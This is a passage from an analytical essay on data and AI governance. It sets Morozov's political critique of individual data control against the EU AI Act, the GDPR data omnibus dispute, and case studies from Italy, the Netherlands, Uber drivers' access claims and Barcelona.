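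This works well for lifts, where most people agree about what counts as an accident. But suppose a credit model wrongly rejects 5% of reliable applicants from one group and 10% from another. Engineers can measure the gap, but whether it is tolerable is a political question, and a standard must either set a limit or leave that decision to the provider. Elected bodies keep some control. The standards are voluntary, the Commission decides whether to recognise them, and Parliament or a member state can object. Even so, Morozov's objection to O'Reilly, that regulators would have to treat a disputed goal as settled, applies more strongly to this part of the Act than his objection to individual control does.

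The standards organisations have also affected when the law applies. According to European Parliament Research, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and this was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its vote for the postponement on 16 June. The resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, is dated 8 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The rules for listed uses such as credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation covers only listed uses, so applicants are unlikely to get much from it before December 2027. By October 2026 only one of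 the standards, on quality management, had been published.

Many in business think the AI Act does too much. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. That September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. They had a fair point about timing, since a company can hardly plan to meet standards that do not exist. But a delay does not improve the rules, and meanwhile people refused credit have to rely on the GDPR.

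### The dispute over the data omnibus

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the data omnibus, a separate law that would amend the GDPR and related rules. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (document ST 14756/2026). An attempt two weeks earlier had failed (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

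The Council kept the definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow it, against the advice of the EU's own data protection supervisor, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But a new article on pseudonymised data, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Daten-Omnibus*, would make part of the same change. Pseudonymised data, in which a code or other substitute replaces the name, would not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. A company could then study the patterns in a group without most of the GDPR applying to it, and credit scores come from such patterns.

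The most disputed provision, Article 88bis, would confirm that companies may use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. The governments had opposed such a rule in April, when Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on an earlier draft. Latvia had warned in comments to the Council of the EU (2026) that special exceptions for AI would undermine a law meant to apply equally to every technology. In June, Denmark complained in other comments to the Council of the EU (2026) that little simplification was left with the AI rule gone.

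noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the vote, calls the outcome "digital expropriation". It argues that the text simply assumes that a company's interest in AI overrides people's rights, even for old chats and for people who were never its customers. The Council did add references to safeguards and to the right to object, but noyb points out that these apply to any use of data anyway. It expects the main winners to be American companies, which hold far more data than their European rivals.

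The Council's main reasons are economic. White quotes Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who presented the agreement, as saying it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Another argument is legal certainty. Cornelißen notes that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, although lawyers dispute whether they may. Cornelißen also notes that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legitimate-interest ground.

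If so, noyb exaggerates when it calls such uses automatically lawful. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions on a leaked September draft, makes a more careful argument that naming AI in the law creates a presumption in its favour, which would tilt every later balancing test. noyb is also right that the safeguards are weak. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. Under the ordinary right, a person has to give reasons from her own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

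Dropping consent would not trouble anyone who accepts Morozov's case against individual control. His argument is concerned with who decides instead, and under Article 88bis the company would decide, subject to later review. Even some of the people who would carry out that review inside companies are uneasy. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish finance opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent.

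Two other changes would affect the rejected loan applicant directly. The Council wants to make it easier for organisations to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, and an access request is how she would learn about her score. The Commission also proposed to confirm that a lender can rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even where a human could have made the decision. The Council's first draft left this out, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, but negotiators could still restore it.

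Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, so noyb's statement that it passed with German support does not match the final vote, though Germany's objections were largely about trade secrets and the lack of an impact study. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Talks on a final text cannot begin until it does.

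## Would a political answer work better?

Morozov ends his essay in MIT Technology Review with four remedies. One is to make information sharing a political subject, by examining schemes that use data to solve public problems and pointing out where they weaken democracy. Another is to refuse to take part, for example by no longer tracking one's own diet and movements. He thinks such "information boycotts" might be justified if nothing else will make policymakers deal with the structural causes of obesity or climate change. He also suggests that turning down money for one's data could be as political as giving up meat.

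He also wants designers to build services that provoke thought. He imagines an app that estimates how many people would lose their health insurance if insurers had as much data as the NSA, rather than one that shows a customer how much she could save by recording her exercise. His last, vaguer remedy is for readers to drop fixed ideas about how digital services work and connect, and to care more about what happens to democracy than to the internet.

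Danaher, in his IEET post, summed up the four proposals as old-fashioned consciousness-raising and activism. He saw merit in them but worried they were too idealistic. If capitalism and bureaucracy are as powerful as Morozov says, activism from below may not be enough to overturn them. Danaher had no better answer. He had once suggested that enhancing people's abilities could help keep experts from taking over politics, but he doubted any realistic enhancement would let people keep up with algorithms.

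Danaher's objection is most damaging to the boycott. If insurers charge people more for refusing to share their data, as Morozov predicts, a lone boycotter pays higher premiums while the insurer loses very little. She needs many others to refuse with her, and somebody has to organise them.

Hollywood's screenwriters managed this in 2023. The journalist Brian Merchant describes their strike in *The AI We Deserve*, a forum by Morozov, Eno and others (2024). The Writers Guild of America refused to let studios generate scripts with AI, and won its members the right to decide how to use AI in their own writing for the three years of the contract. Merchant points out that the guild is unusually powerful, and that illustrators and copywriters, who often work freelance, are in a weaker position. The guild could bargain for all its members and sign a contract that bound the studios, but people who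 wear fitness trackers have no such organization.

The insurance app has a different problem. From January 2014, less than three months after the essay appeared, the Affordable Care Act barred American insurers from refusing individual customers, or charging them more, because of their health. Employers could still offer discounts to staff who met health targets. But in the individual market, an accurate app would have had to show that few people would lose their cover if insurers had more data, because the law protected them.

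### From refusal to public ownership

Morozov's proposals soon became more ambitious. In *The rise of data and the death of politics*, an essay for the Observer, Morozov (2014) turned to the welfare state. He borrowed the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben's idea that modern governments manage the effects of problems because dealing with the causes is difficult and expensive. One of his examples is a 2013 report in which Westminster council and a think tank proposed using smartcards to link claimants' housing and council benefits to their gym visits. Sensors that count those visits can't measure the power of food companies or the effects of class.

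As an alternative, Morozov proposed replacing some welfare services with a guaranteed basic income. He wanted welfare to be decentralised and "ultrastable", the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby's term for systems that can adapt to unforeseen disturbances. Cash fits this description fairly well, since recipients can spend it on needs that no official anticipated. Morozov also called for a communications infrastructure that was free to use, hard to track and open to subversive uses. He blamed the left for having no technology policy that could produce one.

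In *Socialize the Data Centres*, a 2015 interview with New Left Review, Morozov said he had stopped looking for better ways to regulate Google and Facebook and now asked who should own the data and the infrastructure. He thought the companies' advantage came mainly from their data and much less from their algorithms, so the only way to curb their power was to take data out of the market altogether. Citizens would own the data but could not sell them. Companies would pay a licence fee and see only certain attributes of the information. The state would pass and enforce the necessary law but would not have to run the system.

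In 2013 Morozov recommended withholding data, but by 2015 he wanted the stock of data to grow, provided it stayed out of corporate hands. He argued that a bus network could work much better if planners knew where everyone was, and that a single provider of information services would serve users better than two hundred. He said he was not against monitoring devices as such. Someone who followed his earlier advice and refused to be tracked would make the system he wanted in 2015 work less well.

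He developed the plan after the scandal over Facebook's handling of user data. In *After the Facebook scandal it’s time to base the digital economy*, Morozov (2018) proposed that people own most data in common. Facebook and Google's parent company, Alphabet, would pay for access, while universities, libraries and city governments might get it cheaply or free. Facebook could still offer services based on constant surveillance, but only "at a very high cost, under complete supervision" and with its users' full consent. Morozov still required consent but no longer relied on it alone.

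He also had a good reply to people who wanted companies to pay each user a dividend. Much of the value of data comes only from combining many people's records, so dividing a company's revenue by its number of users does not show what each is owed. When a person walks down a street with publicly funded sensors, the data they collect may belong more naturally to the city's residents collectively than to her.

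Morozov doesn't make an economic argument for the fee, but there is one. If data externalities make data too cheap, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a charge on its use could correct the price, much as a pollution tax does. But shared access can leave customers worse off, as it did in Jin and Vasserman's simulation.

Morozov wrote that Europe could keep its data protection tradition and should only "redirect its focus", by combining data protection with an economic and democratic programme that keeps citizens in control of data and AI. He thought more data protection, higher taxes and stronger competition law were fine in themselves but inadequate. This is a milder view of law than he took at the start of his 2013 essay, and his plan depends on a law that changes who owns data.

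Governments might abuse a public store of data. Morozov concedes this, but replies that the current system produces just as many abuses, which people treat as exceptions, and cites Snowden's revelations as an example. This reply is weak because Snowden revealed, among other things, that the NSA obtained data from technology companies, so his leaks are evidence of what governments do with large stores of data within their reach. A public store would be easier for governments to reach, including for the health, tax and environment departments that Morozov worried about in 2013.

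Zona-M's *Data stored by governments?* (2018) makes a similar complaint about a debate in which Morozov proposed that the government store all consumer data and treat them "the way Norway treats oil". It asks what the point is of replacing Facebook and Google with the same thing under another owner. Morozov's 2015 version is easier to defend because it allows bodies other than the state to run the system and requires a strong legal check on every request for data. But he worried in the same interview that too much "legalism" would make the system unworkable. He never settled how much would be too much, and citizens would need to know that before trusting the system.

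### Morozov on AI and regulation

In Eurozine's *Digital socialism*, Morozov urges social democrats to leave "the comfort zone of regulation" and campaign for radically different infrastructures. His recent essays on AI have the same emphasis. In *The AI We Deserve*, the lead essay in a 2024 Boston Review forum, he asks what computing might have become without the Cold War's influence. He admires Project Cybersyn, through which Salvador Allende's government in Chile tried to give workers the information they needed to manage key industries. He also likes participatory budgeting, where software can show residents the consequences of different spending options before they choose. He writes that democratic AI "requires actual democracy" and that "policy tweaks" cannot supply it.

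Morozov does not think domestic ownership is enough either. In his reply to the forum's other contributors, he doubts the value of India Stack, a set of public digital systems for identity and payments, because he thinks it mainly serves India's own capitalists. In October 2025, he announced an essay on the "emptiness" of the rhetoric behind "sovereign AI", the idea that countries should have their own AI (Morozov, 2025).

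Morozov's *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter in late 2025, criticises the economist Aaron Benanav's plan for democratically governed boards that would direct investment by several criteria, such as ecology and free time. Morozov objects that the boards would apply people's existing values while the use of AI is changing those values. He prefers many local experiments, such as a city maintaining open AI models for its schools and clinics under rules set by residents. He writes that the task is "not simply to regulate or redistribute" technologies whose basic shape people take for granted.

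Neither essay mentions the AI Act, nor does Morozov's reply in the forum, though it is reasonable to guess that he finds the Act too narrow. His objection to Benanav creates a difficulty for his own 2013 remedy. If people have no stable point of view from which to govern AI, they have none from which to debate it publicly. Yet a welfare office has to decide whether to use a scoring system before anyone knows how the experiments turn out.

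### Italy's income meter

The main example of data-driven government in Morozov's 2013 essay is the *redditometro*, or income meter, which the Italian tax authority uses to estimate people's incomes from their spending. A ministerial decree of December 2012 set out a new version that covered more than a hundred kinds of expense. Where the authority had no record of a household's spending on an item, it could use an average from the national statistics institute.

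In November 2013, a month after the essay appeared, Italy's data protection authority completed a review of the system. It ruled that the tax authority could count recorded expenses and the running costs of things a taxpayer was known to own, such as a car. But the tax authority could not use averages alone to decide how much someone spent on food or clothes, because the average for a type of household is weak evidence of what a particular person spends. It also had to inform taxpayers properly about how it used their data. Taxpayers did not have to complain or withhold anything to benefit from these rules.

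The regulator did not decide whether Italy should fight tax evasion this way. Morozov complained in 2014 that such tools are "toothless" against super-rich families who move money offshore or get exemptions written into law. A more accurate income meter has the same weakness.

Politicians decided what happened to the meter next. In 2018 a new government repealed the rules behind it for tax years from 2016 onwards, and required consultation with consumer associations before new rules could be issued. In May 2024 the deputy economy minister, Maurizio Leo, issued new rules. Parties in his own coalition protested, and within days Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni suspended the rules, promising that her government would never introduce a "tax Big Brother". That August the government brought the meter back, but only for taxpayers whose estimated income exceeds the declared amount by at least a fifth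 and by roughly €70,000.

This was the kind of open political argument Morozov asked for, and it changed the system far more than the regulator did. It is less clear whether it helped democracy. The new threshold directs attention to larger discrepancies, which he might welcome, but it also protects many people who understate their income by less than the threshold. Offshore wealth remained as hard to reach as before.

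### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It combined different agencies' records, including those on work, housing, debts and benefits, and used a secret risk model to pick out people for investigation. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Parliament had approved the legislation for SyRI with little debate, despite criticism from the data protection authority.

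A group of civil rights organisations and two well-known writers sued the state, and FNV, the largest Dutch trade union, joined them. They also ran a public campaign, and residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods protested with the union's support. Rotterdam's mayor stopped the project there in 2019.

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But nobody outside the government could check the risk model, and people could not know whether it had flagged them. The court also saw a risk that the system would discriminate against people in poorer areas. It used the GDPR's principles of transparency and purpose limitation to interpret Article 8, but left open whether SyRI made automated decisions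 under Article 22 of the GDPR. The government did not appeal.

SyRI is hard to fit into a contrast between law and politics. A court stopped the system on privacy grounds, and it did so for everyone, whether or not they had tried to protect their own data. But the case reached the court because organisations had the money and patience to bring it. Elected politicians had created SyRI, and they could try again, since the court had objected to the lack of safeguards and had not ruled out data linking. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a different law on sharing data between public bodies and some private ones, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

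### Uber drivers and the right of access

James Farrar, a former Uber driver in Britain, founded Worker Info Exchange to help drivers obtain their data. With the App Drivers and Couriers Union, it supported drivers who used the GDPR's right of access to find out how Uber assigned work, set pay and dismissed people. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters.

In March 2021 the district court rejected many of the drivers' demands, but it also rejected Uber's argument that they were abusing the right of access by seeking data for a labour dispute. In April 2023 the appeal court found largely for the drivers. Uber had dismissed some of them after its software flagged possible fraud, and the court considered human involvement in those dismissals little more than symbolic. Uber therefore had to explain the decisions. When its explanation was inadequate, a court ordered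 it to pay €584,000 in penalties. In January 2024, after complaints from more than 170 French drivers, the Dutch data protection authority announced a €10 million fine against Uber in a separate case, partly for making access requests needlessly difficult.

The right of access belongs to individuals, but the drivers used it collectively. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford, combined data that 258 British drivers had obtained from Uber, covering about 1.5 million trips. It found that Uber's share of fares had risen after the company introduced dynamic pricing, and that drivers' hourly pay had fallen in real terms. One driver's records could not have shown this. The Council's plan to make it easier to refuse access requests could therefore affect unions as well as individuals.

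But explaining low pay doesn't raise it, and the drivers gained most from employment law, when the UK Supreme Court ruled in February 2021 that they were workers entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Farrar had helped to bring that case too. The EU's platform work directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, combines the two approaches. Platforms must give workers' representatives information about their algorithms, and a person must make any decision to close a worker's account. Unions and politicians had to fight for these rules, which workers will rely on as law.

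### Barcelona's data commons

In his 2018 article, Morozov mentioned "a few brave data ownership experiments" by cities. Barcelona's was the best known. Ada Colau, a housing activist, became mayor in 2015, and her chief technology officer, Francesca Bria, wanted the city to treat data as a common resource. Bria and Morozov co-wrote *Rethinking the Smart City* (2018).

The city's most practical tool was its purchasing power. The city added contract clauses that gave it rights over data suppliers collected while providing public services. Bria told Wired in 2018 that Vodafone now had to give the city machine-readable data every month, which the company had previously kept for itself. Such clauses affect only companies that want the city's business. Facebook and Google did not need a contract with Barcelona to collect data on its residents, and the city could not make them pay.

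Barcelona also took part in DECODE, a research project that ran from 2017 to 2019 with about €5 million of EU money. In one trial, residents could sign a petition by proving that they lived in the city without revealing who they were. They could also choose whether to add their age group, gender or district to a shared set of statistics. The trials were small, and the statistics still depended on what each person chose to share. DECODE therefore combined a collective purpose with the individual control that Morozov had criticised.

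Decidim, a platform the city launched in 2016 for proposals and public debate, lasted longer. Tens of thousands of people used it to help draw up the city's plan for Colau's first term. Because the software is free, other cities and organisations could adopt it, and the EU used it for its Conference on the Future of Europe. Decidim remained in use after Colau lost office in 2023. It is closer to the public communications infrastructure Morozov called for in 2014 than to the data commons he proposed in 2018, and it did not require a country to take ownership of anyone's data.
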